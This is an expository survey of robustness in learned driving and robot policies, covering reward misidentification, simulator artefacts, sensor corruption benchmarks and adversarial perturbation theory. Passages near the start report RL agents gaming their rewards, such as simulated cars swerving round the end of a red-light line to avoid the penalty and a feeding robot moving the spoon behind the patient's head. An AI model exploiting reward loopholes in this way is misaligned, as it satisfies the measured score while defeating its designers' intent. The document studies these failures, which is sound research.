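In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward made 52,326 comparisons per task, so human error played no part in the main results. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

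| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the reward was wrong.

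The feeding robot's true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the patient's mouth in either direction, as −|d| does, where d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth and is negative when the spoon is behind it. Nearly all the training attempts approached from the front, where d is positive and −d equals −|d|. The network learned something closer to −d. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 but −d is +20, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and beyond. The held-out comparisons came from similar attempts, so they could not reveal the mistake.

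*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses a similar example, an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If every good attempt goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no comparison covered. When Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for straying from the training attempts, it did even worse. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a great deal in the reaching task, but leaving out relevant inputs did harm. When the reward network could not observe the food on the spoon, feeding succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent when it could.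 The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Adding errors to the comparisons also lowered success, even though accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high.

### Regularities of the simulator

Driving policies need far more trial and error than is safe on the road, so researchers train them in simulators, which have their own regularities. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a clear case in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They used self-play to train policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. In self-play, the same policy controls all the moving cars in a scene and learns from all of them.

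The researchers' simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and cars lost points for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swerved into that lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the red light without a penalty. They still did this in another simulator, CARLA, which counts it as a violation. About 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA were of this kind. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the first simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes.

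Unlike the CoinRun agent, these cars scored well on the reward as written, but the reward was wrong. In both cases, a substitute for the intended rule worked throughout training.

Simulated vehicles can also be too regular. The Tartu cars at first turned by exactly the angle the policy output. In CARLA, where steering is less direct, policies trained this way steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Sisask and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each car's steering and acceleration by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. They did not give the policy these factors, so it could no longer depend on the car responding in one exact way.

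A harder-to-spot regularity in the *DriveZero* simulator is that a car that gets well ahead of the recorded human driver meets less new traffic. The simulator builds scenes from recorded drives, in which some road users appear only later. If the simulated car has left the recorded path by then, one of them might appear on top of it. To prevent such collisions, the simulator adds new road users only while the car is within five metres of where the human was at that moment. A policy could in principle exploit this, but the trained policy did well in a separate simulator, so it probably did not depend on it much.

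### Randomised simulation

The standard remedy for accidental correlations is to vary everything that should not matter. In a simulator, the designer can set these features at random, which makes them independent of the right action.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took randomisation furthest. Gigaflow, their system at Apple, trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored eight maps, added noise to the cars' motion and observations, and gave each simulated driver a different reward. Some drivers were penalised little for running red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No driver could observe another's reward, so each had to cope with a mixture of driving styles. Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks. On one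 benchmark, it collided in 187 of 44,097 short scenes, and the researchers judged only five of those collisions both avoidable and the policy's fault.

Randomisation covers only what somebody thought to vary. Sisask and colleagues randomised the colours and timing of the lights, the friction of the road and the drivers' rewards, but the red line always ended at the edge of the lane. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow's maps are all variants of a small synthetic family, with no construction sites, crashed cars or jaywalkers. Their simulator at the company Applied Intuition adds these to real street maps, but someone still has to decide what to include.

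Most of these simulators also give the policy the positions of objects directly, so randomising the simulation does not address accidental correlations in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

### When the other drivers are copies

In self-play, a policy trains among copies of itself, so it can come to rely on how those copies drive. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* by changing the traffic. Their self-trained policy almost never caused a collision among copies of itself. Its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high among cars that followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, because it had learned to drive among drivers who reacted as it would. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap, and a more detailed reward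 widened it.

The Tartu policies showed a similar dependence. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59 per cent the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, which car gave way changed in only one encounter. The reward did not cover giving way, so the cars had developed their own convention, which a human driver would not expect.

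A small amount of human driving data can correct some of this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions to which the first network assigned a low probability. Among replayed human traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent of scenes, but the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. Replayed cars cannot react, so this was only a partial test of driving among people.

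These experiments measure only how much a policy relies on the behaviour of other cars and on stop lines. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues came closest to a general check. They removed road users one at a time and measured how much the policy's choice of action changed. In the two scenes they show, the policy responded mainly to the road users that mattered. This is encouraging, but two scenes cannot rule out shortcuts elsewhere.

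### From simulated objects to camera images

A self-driving car has to work from camera images, and realistic images are slow to generate. *RAD* (2025) uses them anyway, improving an imitation-trained policy by reinforcement learning in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. Other projects first train a teacher that receives the exact positions of everything, which is faster because it needs no images, and then train a camera-based student to copy it. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the student drives and the teacher labels the situations the student gets into, as the expert does in DAgger. *OPTED* (2026) starts with policies that have already learned from human drivers and improves them with a teacher that needs no images.

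The student in *DriveZero* learns from recorded camera images, each paired with the path the teacher would take from there, and never drives during training. After training that included 237,000 extra simulated scenes, it scored 95.3 on the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. On a harder test, those scenes raised its score in the follow-up situations from 60.8 to 69.1, while its score in the original ones fell slightly, from 84.1 to 82.3. Training on scenes away from the recorded path evidently helped it recover.

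The teacher's own results warrant more caution because it was trained and tested with the same two kinds of traffic, replayed cars and cars that followed a simple distance-keeping rule. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that this overlap can hide overfitting. Xiaomi uses a self-play version for real-world deployment because rule-based and replayed cars do not respond as real drivers do.

Copying a teacher also reintroduces the problems of imitation learning. The student receives the car's speed along with the images, and its high benchmark scores do not show how much it relies on the speed. Blanking the student's cameras or falsifying its speed reading, as Li and colleagues did with VAD, could test this.

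## Weather, glare and sensor faults in learned perception

Blanking a planner's cameras shows whether it uses them at all. On the road, it is more common for fog, low sun, mud on a lens or a failing sensor to spoil only part of the input.

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

A corruption can harm a network by destroying information. When low sun shines into a lens, every point brighter than the sensor's limit gets the same maximum value. A white lorry and an empty sky can then produce identical patches, which no network can tell apart using only that frame.

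A corruption can also leave the information in place but change its form. If software halves every pixel value in a daytime picture, doubling the values restores the picture almost exactly. A network trained only on bright pictures may still fail on the dim one.

If a corruption makes two different scenes produce the same sensor input, the information that distinguished them is lost. If a calculation can undo the corruption, the best possible policy performs as well as it would on clean input, and any loss in performance comes from the network's training. Most real corruptions erase some information and distort other information reversibly. Fog, for example, hides a distant car but only lowers the contrast of a nearby one.

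Training can teach a network to interpret information in an unfamiliar form, but lost information has to come from another sensor, an earlier frame, a map or some other source. Retraining on corrupted examples is also a rough test of whether the information a policy needs is still available. If retraining restores the policy's success, that information must have been present in the damaged input or in another one.

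### How a corruption benchmark works

To test perception in bad weather, researchers usually corrupt clean recordings with software, following ImageNet-C, an earlier test for image classifiers. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies this method to driving video. Aher filmed ten clips of about four seconds each in Michigan and applied 12 types of corruption to each at five levels of severity, producing 600 corrupted clips. The types include weather (fog, rain, snow, glare), optical faults such as a blurred or dirty lens, and sensor faults such as overexposure. Each corrupted frame lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original, so any difference in a network's output must come from the corruption.

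The usual summary is a ratio:

share of performance kept = score on corrupted input / score on clean input

The vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT completed 92.50 per cent of a set of simulated robot tasks under clean conditions and 48.64 per cent under disturbed ones. The ratio of disturbed to clean performance is 48.64 / 92.50 = 0.526, so the model kept about 53 per cent of its clean performance. For scores that count errors, a ratio above 1 means that the corruption did harm.

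The ratio of a planner's collision rate in fog to its rate in clear weather can mislead unless both rates are reported. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested driving planners in simulated fog. UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.13 per cent in clear weather to 0.56 per cent in fog, a ratio of 4.3. The rate for OpenEMMA, a planner built on a language model, went from 0.58 to 0.57 per cent, a ratio of about 1. The two planners collided about equally often in fog, and OpenEMMA looks more robust only because it collided much more often than UniAD in clear weather.

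### Object detectors

The main driving data sets contain little bad weather, so in 2023 researchers made corrupted versions of three of them, called KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. According to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), they used 27 types of corruption. *RoboFusion* (2024) adds that they corrupted only the validation data, so the tests measure how well a detector handles corruption that was absent from its training data. Robo3D took a similar approach for lidar alone, and RoboBEV added damaged cameras and missing frames. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupted both the lidar and the camera data of nuScenes at several levels of severity.

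Scores on these benchmarks have risen. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboDistill, a detector that uses lidar and cameras. In simulated fog and snow on KITTI-C, it scored 86.71 out of 100 for finding cars, compared with 62.58 for the earlier detector LoGoNet.

However, RoboDistill was trained on the same types of corruption used in this test. Its image encoder started as a general model for outlining objects in pictures. Song, Liu and colleagues then corrupted driving images with all the benchmark's corruption types at all five severities, hid three quarters of each image, and trained the encoder to reconstruct the clean original. The high score suggests that a good deal of information survives the simulated fog and snow, but it is little guide to how RoboDistill would handle a type of corruption that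 wasn't in its training.

### When one sensor fails

Cameras capture colour and lettering but need light. Lidar emits its own light and measures distance precisely, but its points are sparse and can't show whether a traffic light is red. Radar measures how fast other vehicles are moving and works well in fog, but its resolution is low.

Having several sensors helps only if the network still works when one of them fails. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors of the time failed when the lidar failed, because they combined the sensors in a way that depended on lidar. Adding cameras to lidar had improved these detectors only slightly.

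Tao, Jin and colleagues tested the same problem in closed loop in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026). Their cars drove 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, with a fault that lasted for the whole of each route. The table gives the driving scores.

| Policy | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
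| Uses only the corrupted sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Uses both, with fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With fixed equal weights, adding an undamaged lidar to a damaged camera did not improve the score. It was slightly lower than with the damaged camera alone, though the difference is within the variation between runs. TransFuser learns how to combine the two sensors but doesn't check whether either is damaged.

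VG-SAF, the system that Tao and colleagues propose, estimates how unreliable each small region of each sensor's data is. It multiplies the features from that region by

weight = t · exp(−η · V)

where V is the estimated unreliability, η is a positive number set in training, and t is the sensor's share of trust. The shares for camera and lidar add up to 1. With η = 1, raising V from 0 to 3 cuts the weight to a twentieth. Mud on the left of the lens therefore reduces the influence of the left of the picture while the right still counts. To teach the network to estimate V, the researchers added faults by software, which recorded exactly where the damage was.

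This works less well for damage that the network doesn't detect. Losing the camera signal completely raised the estimated unreliability 37-fold, but a colour shift hardly changed it. Since the trust shares always add up to 1, they can indicate only which sensor is better. When both sensors got worse together, the weight on the camera kept rising. Most of the test faults were also of types that VG-SAF had been trained on. Without scores for healthy sensors, we can't tell what share of its normal performance it kept.

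A car that relies only on cameras, as Tesla's do, has no other type of sensor to use when visibility is poor, and Teslas have crashed in such conditions.

### Planners in simulated weather

Liao and colleagues compared planners on nuScenes under simulated darkness, excessive brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur. Some were conventional end-to-end planners, and others used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs the planned path as text. The researchers built their own versions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on the same underlying model. The corrupted columns below are averages over the six conditions.

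| Planner | Path error, clean (m) | Path error, corrupted (m) | Collisions, clean (%) | Collisions, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

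Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners withstand sensor corruption better. UniAD's collision rate rose fivefold, while DriveVLM's rose by about half. But the test was open-loop, on nuScenes, and OpenEMMA receives five seconds of the car's own speed and curvature along with a single front image. Like VAD in fog, OpenEMMA may have held steady because it relied little on the image.

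Adding lidar and radar improved RoboDriveVLM, but the researchers added both at once, so radar's own contribution is unknown. The version with both sensors did worst in the dark, with a path error of 0.57 metres, although darkness was the only condition that left the lidar data intact. In snow, which corrupted both camera and lidar data, the error was only 0.42 metres. Unless the simulated darkness was much harsher than the snow, the model evidently did not switch to relying on lidar in the dark.

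Damaged text can also harm planners that read it. Deleting words from RoboDriveVLM's written prompt raised its path error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres, far more than any simulated weather did. Random letter errors raised DriveVLM's path error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres. Liao and colleagues cut RoboDriveVLM's error with deleted words from 1.35 to 0.67 metres by briefly training the model further on 32 test samples. They trained it towards whichever answer it was most confident in, choosing among those from the cameras, the lidar and everything combined.

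### Robot arms in changed conditions

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and many policies now succeed at more than 90 per cent of them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time and tested ten policies. These are the success rates, in per cent, for four of them:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
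|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Light | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose mattered most. Some of the camera changes were large and could put the camera twice as far away or well round to the side, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. The failures from a new starting pose are more surprising, because the images were undamaged and still showed the arm, the objects and the target.

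A camera on the arm's wrist gave a good deal of protection because it moves with the gripper, so its view changes little when someone moves the main camera or dims the room. When the researchers blacked out only the main camera, three of the policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero, so these policies do depend on camera images, unlike a planner that can manage with its speed reading.

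In 2,000 trials per combination, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse under two simultaneous changes than multiplying their separate effects would predict. For example, if noise alone left 80 per cent of a policy's success intact and new lighting alone left 90 per cent, the prediction for both together would be 72 per cent. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time will therefore tend to overstate how well a robot performs on a dark day with a dirty lens.

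*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 22 disturbances at three severities, including faults in the arm's own position readings and delays in carrying out commands. Each of seven policies made 13,200 disturbed attempts. The policies had succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of clean attempts, and they kept 50 to 65 per cent of that success under disturbance. Clean scores were a poor guide to disturbed scores. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95 per cent of clean attempts, but in 57 and 50 per cent of disturbed ones, respectively.

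Hiding 10 to 40 per cent of the image did the most harm, reducing the policies' success rate to 33 per cent of its clean level on average. Errors in the reported position of the gripper came next, reducing it to 39 per cent of that level, and delayed commands reduced it to 48 per cent. The gripper errors had an effect similar to that of the false speed reading that threw off the driving planners.

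The same image corruption can make one policy fail almost completely while another keeps most of its success. As motion blur got stronger, π0.5 went from 67 per cent of its success rate on uncorrupted inputs to 36 and then 0.5, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68 per cent throughout. The blurred images must still have contained enough information for many of the tasks, so π0.5 failed mainly because it could not use them in that form. With all joint readings from the arm missing, however, TBD-VLA kept 0.5 per cent of its success rate while π0.5 was hardly affected, presumably because it could get what it needed from the cameras.

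### Are changed instructions understood or ignored?

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change tested. A policy might still succeed after rewording because it processes the new wording correctly or because its output doesn't depend on the instruction.

Fei and colleagues ran two further tests to find out. In the first, they gave the policies an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involved picking out an object, and did much worse only on long tasks with several steps. In the second, they named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the soup. A policy that understood the instruction would have done worse in the first test and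 better in the second. As in the LangForce tests, the scene alone was often enough to identify the task.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for ACT, an older type of policy. Changing the instruction barely affected ACT, even when the new instruction was random words or blank, so ACT must have been relying on something else.

But the text does affect the policies. When Chen and colleagues added one to three distracting clauses to the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.4 per cent of its clean level, and a single clause was enough. With typing errors, paraphrases or vaguer wording, it kept about 65 per cent of its clean level. Five of the other six policies coped far better with the added clauses. So an unfamiliar kind of instruction can disrupt OpenVLA-OFT's movements, even though the policy seems not to use the instruction to choose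 the object. The cause is unclear, but the exact format may matter, since the distracting text in LIBERO-Plus had a less drastic effect.

### Training on corrupted data

The most direct remedy is to include the corruptions in training. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful attempts under changed conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, and from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent with image noise. Most of the earlier drop in performance therefore came from input unlike the original training data, although the wrist camera may have captured some of what the moved camera no longer showed.

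Success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. Moving the camera changes the picture but not the movement the arm has to make. A new starting pose requires a different movement, which may be harder to learn from the same number of examples.

As with RoboDistill, the policy was trained on the same kinds of change it later faced in the test. Such training may not help with other kinds of disturbance, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, found a discouraging case when they tested BYOVLA, a method that finds irrelevant parts of the image that affect the policy and paints over them. It raised success under visual disturbances by 4 percentage points on average, but made no difference to success under disturbances of the instruction, the surroundings or the arm's movements.

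One method trains the policy on many kinds of disturbance. It mostly uses the kind that has done the most harm so far, but sometimes tries others. It penalises the policy for changing its action when a disturbance leaves the task the same, and it also trains the policy with the most harmful errors it can find in the actions themselves. Over 17 disturbances, success rose by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. On a real arm with four kinds of disturbance, the method beat π0 by 30 points when both had 100 demonstrations.

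Training a robot in difficult conditions doesn't always remove the difficulty. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 16,000 demonstrations, half of them in cluttered scenes. It still succeeded 61 per cent of the time in cluttered scenes, compared with 70 per cent in clean ones. Clutter blocks the arm's path as well as its view, so the task itself becomes harder.

### Stored images of the road

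An old photograph may still show a stop sign that is now covered in mud. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives planners street-level pictures of the route ahead, taken from Google Street View every five metres. At each moment, the planner receives 20 of them in compressed form, covering about the next 100 metres. The stored data for 6.5 square kilometres takes up 939 megabytes.

The researchers laid images of dirt and frost over the camera pictures in the harder test set of NAVSIM.

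| Camera condition | Score without stored images | Score with stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud lowered the planner's score by 53 per cent without the stored images and by 33 per cent with them. Frost lowered the score by nearly the same proportion with or without the stored images, so most of their advantage in frost was already present with clean cameras.

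Stored images can be out of date or show the wrong place. Yeon and colleagues simulated this by supplying images from 500 metres away. A simple version of the system dropped from 47.9 to 38.5, well below the planner with no stored images. The full version, which can also use a set of fixed, learned values when the images don't fit the scene, dropped only from 48.6 to 45.3. Even accurate stored images show only things that don't move, so they can't reveal a pedestrian hidden by the mud.

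### Simulated and real bad weather

Nearly all these results come from corruptions made by software. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked whether such tests predict performance in real bad weather. They used many networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, trained on the same ordinary street images. They compared each network's score on synthetic corruptions with its score on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

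Across the networks, the average scores had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 that it is no help. Individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two don't look much alike. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Real fog thickens with distance, which a haze laid evenly over a picture does not reproduce. Night involves headlights, deep shadows and sensor noise as well as lower brightness.

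A high correlation means that networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. The scores themselves can still differ, so a benchmark can help a developer choose between two networks without showing how often either will miss a pedestrian in real fog. The study also tested only image labelling, not lidar or driving. Its networks had not been trained on the synthetic corruptions, and the correlation could be weaker for networks that had, since that training might raise their synthetic scores more than their real-world ones.

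For robot arms, Morgan and colleagues report that success in their simulated tests correlated strongly with success on real hardware. Tao and colleagues got all their driving results from a simulator, and they warn that real sensor faults may differ from simulated ones in texture, duration and position in the image.

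## How small input errors become wrong actions

Fog or mud degrades an image in the same way whichever network processes it, but somebody creates a worst-case perturbation by searching for the change that does the most harm to one particular network.

### Adding up many small changes

Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1 or −1, and every input changes by a small amount e, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about e·√n. If someone chooses each direction to lower the score, none of the changes cancel out and the score falls by e·n, which is √n times as much.

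A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, so the ratio is about 388. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and e is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record, random changes shift the score by about 1.5 and worst-case changes shift it by about 590. If the score was 100 above the threshold for "stop sign", only the worst-case changes would reverse the decision.

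Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument against the earlier idea that networks are easy to fool because they are irregular. Even the simplest linear model is easy to fool if it has enough inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that the gap between random noise and worst-case perturbations grows with √n for linear classifiers in general.

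### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network isn't a plain sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Let J be the network's error on an image x. The gradient of J says, for each input, whether raising it would raise or lower the error. Their perturbation moves every input by e in the harmful direction:

change = e · sign(∇ₓJ)

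A single calculation can find changes to an image that mislead a network. When each pixel in images of handwritten digits was changed by a quarter of the range from black to white, a standard network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. People can still read such digits easily.

An image can be treated as a point in a space with n dimensions. The smallest worst-case perturbation is the shortest line from that point to the boundary where the network's answer changes. A random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so a random perturbation has to be about √n times as long to reach it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that this √n gap still roughly holds for a non-linear network, as long as the boundary is nearly flat.

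They tested the theory with partly random noise. They picked a random set of m directions out of the n possible ones and searched for the smallest harmful change within that set. The theory predicted that this change would be √(n/m) times as large as the smallest harmful change overall, or 10 times as large when m was a hundredth of n. Two large image networks needed changes only about 4 per cent bigger than predicted, on average. So an attacker limited to a random hundredth of the directions needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see. With purely random noise, one network mistook a cauliflower for an artichoke only when the speckle was clearly visible.

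The linear explanation is not exactly right. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were exactly right, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the worst-case direction than along a random one. This does not undermine Fawzi and colleagues' result, which requires a nearly flat boundary, not a linear network.

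### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the training data leads networks to give answers that lie close to a boundary. In their account, ordinary images contain patterns that predict the right answer well but that a tiny change can reverse.

Let the right answer y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) measure some feature of the image x, scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is useful if

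E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst permitted change δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A fragile feature helps predict the right answer on unaltered inputs, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose y · f(x), the correct label times the feature's value, averages 0.3, and a change too small to notice can shift f by 0.5 in either direction. The worst-case average is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong answer. Ordinary training uses only the average over unaltered inputs, so it does not discourage reliance on such features.

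Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether fragile features predict anything. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, changed the image slightly so that a trained network chose that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. The resulting data set looks mislabelled to a person, with pictures of dogs marked "ship" or "frog". A second network trained only on this data set got 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

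In a harder version, they always relabelled each class as the same other class, so that every dog, for example, became a cat. The visible shapes now consistently went with the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would have done worse than guessing. The second network still got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

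This account connects sensitivity to noise with learned correlations. A network learns to use anything that predicts the answer in training, whether grass beside the road or a faint texture in the pixels. Grass stops helping on a bridge, where there is none. A faint texture might stay reliable everywhere the car goes, yet still fail when someone alters the pixels slightly. The account also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same fragile features.

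### Objections to the fragile-feature account

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case perturbations may have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes by training four more copies of a network from different random starts. If a perturbation also changes the copies' answers, it probably alters a feature of the data. If it changes only the original's answer, it exploits a flaw specific to that network, which they call an adversarial bug.

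Crawford and colleagues took perturbed images and applied the slight random rotations, crops and colour shifts used in the network's training. Images from a standard attack kept their false label about 95 per cent of the time, but images designed to fool only one network went back to the right label about 86 per cent of the time. A sizeable share of very weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly altered fragile features.

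Crawford and colleagues also question another of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, which built a training set meant to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on this set had produced a fairly robust network, apparently because the set contained no fragile features to learn. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, the network classified only 2.0 per cent of perturbed images correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly on perturbed images. They conclude that the supposedly robust data still contained fragile features.

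Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, the correlation is not accidental, since whiskers are good evidence of a cat. The problem is that the network relies too heavily on a detail that is easy to disturb.

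These experiments all used image classifiers. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for the same effect in policies trained to play six Atari games. She computed a perturbation from a single frame of one game and added it to every frame of a different game. Perturbations computed with one method lowered the policies' scores by 31 to 99 per cent of the range between their normal score and the worst possible one. Random noise of the same size lowered them by 3 to 8 per cent. With another method, the drop ranged from 2 to 97 per cent, so perturbations do not always carry over between games. Where they do, the games evidently share fragile features.

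Researchers have also altered real road signs so that recognition networks misread them, although people could still recognise them. This is evidence that perturbations can work despite changes in distance, angle and light. But Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that physical attacks are costly, depend on the surroundings and often do not work in other settings. A car that misreads a sign may also still act correctly if it has a map or recognises the sign in later frames.

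### The true state and the observed one

To see how an input error affects a policy, one has to trace it through to the policy's actions and their consequences. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as a state-adversarial decision process. The world is in state s, but the policy receives a nearby state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted perturbed states. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall that it would have avoided with the correct position.

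An adversary picks the ŝ in B(s) that does the most harm over the whole run. This adversary can be a real attacker, or it can represent the worst sensor error that an engineer wants to allow for.

Let V(s) be the total reward that the policy can expect from state s with correct observations, counting a reward k steps ahead at γᵏ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Let Ṽ(s) be the same total with the adversary present. Zhang and colleagues prove that

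max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

where

α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · (largest possible reward or penalty in one step).

D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in the true state s and in the observed state ŝ. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no action is possible in both states. If a policy brakes with probability 0.9 in s and 0.7 in ŝ, and otherwise keeps going, D is 0.2.

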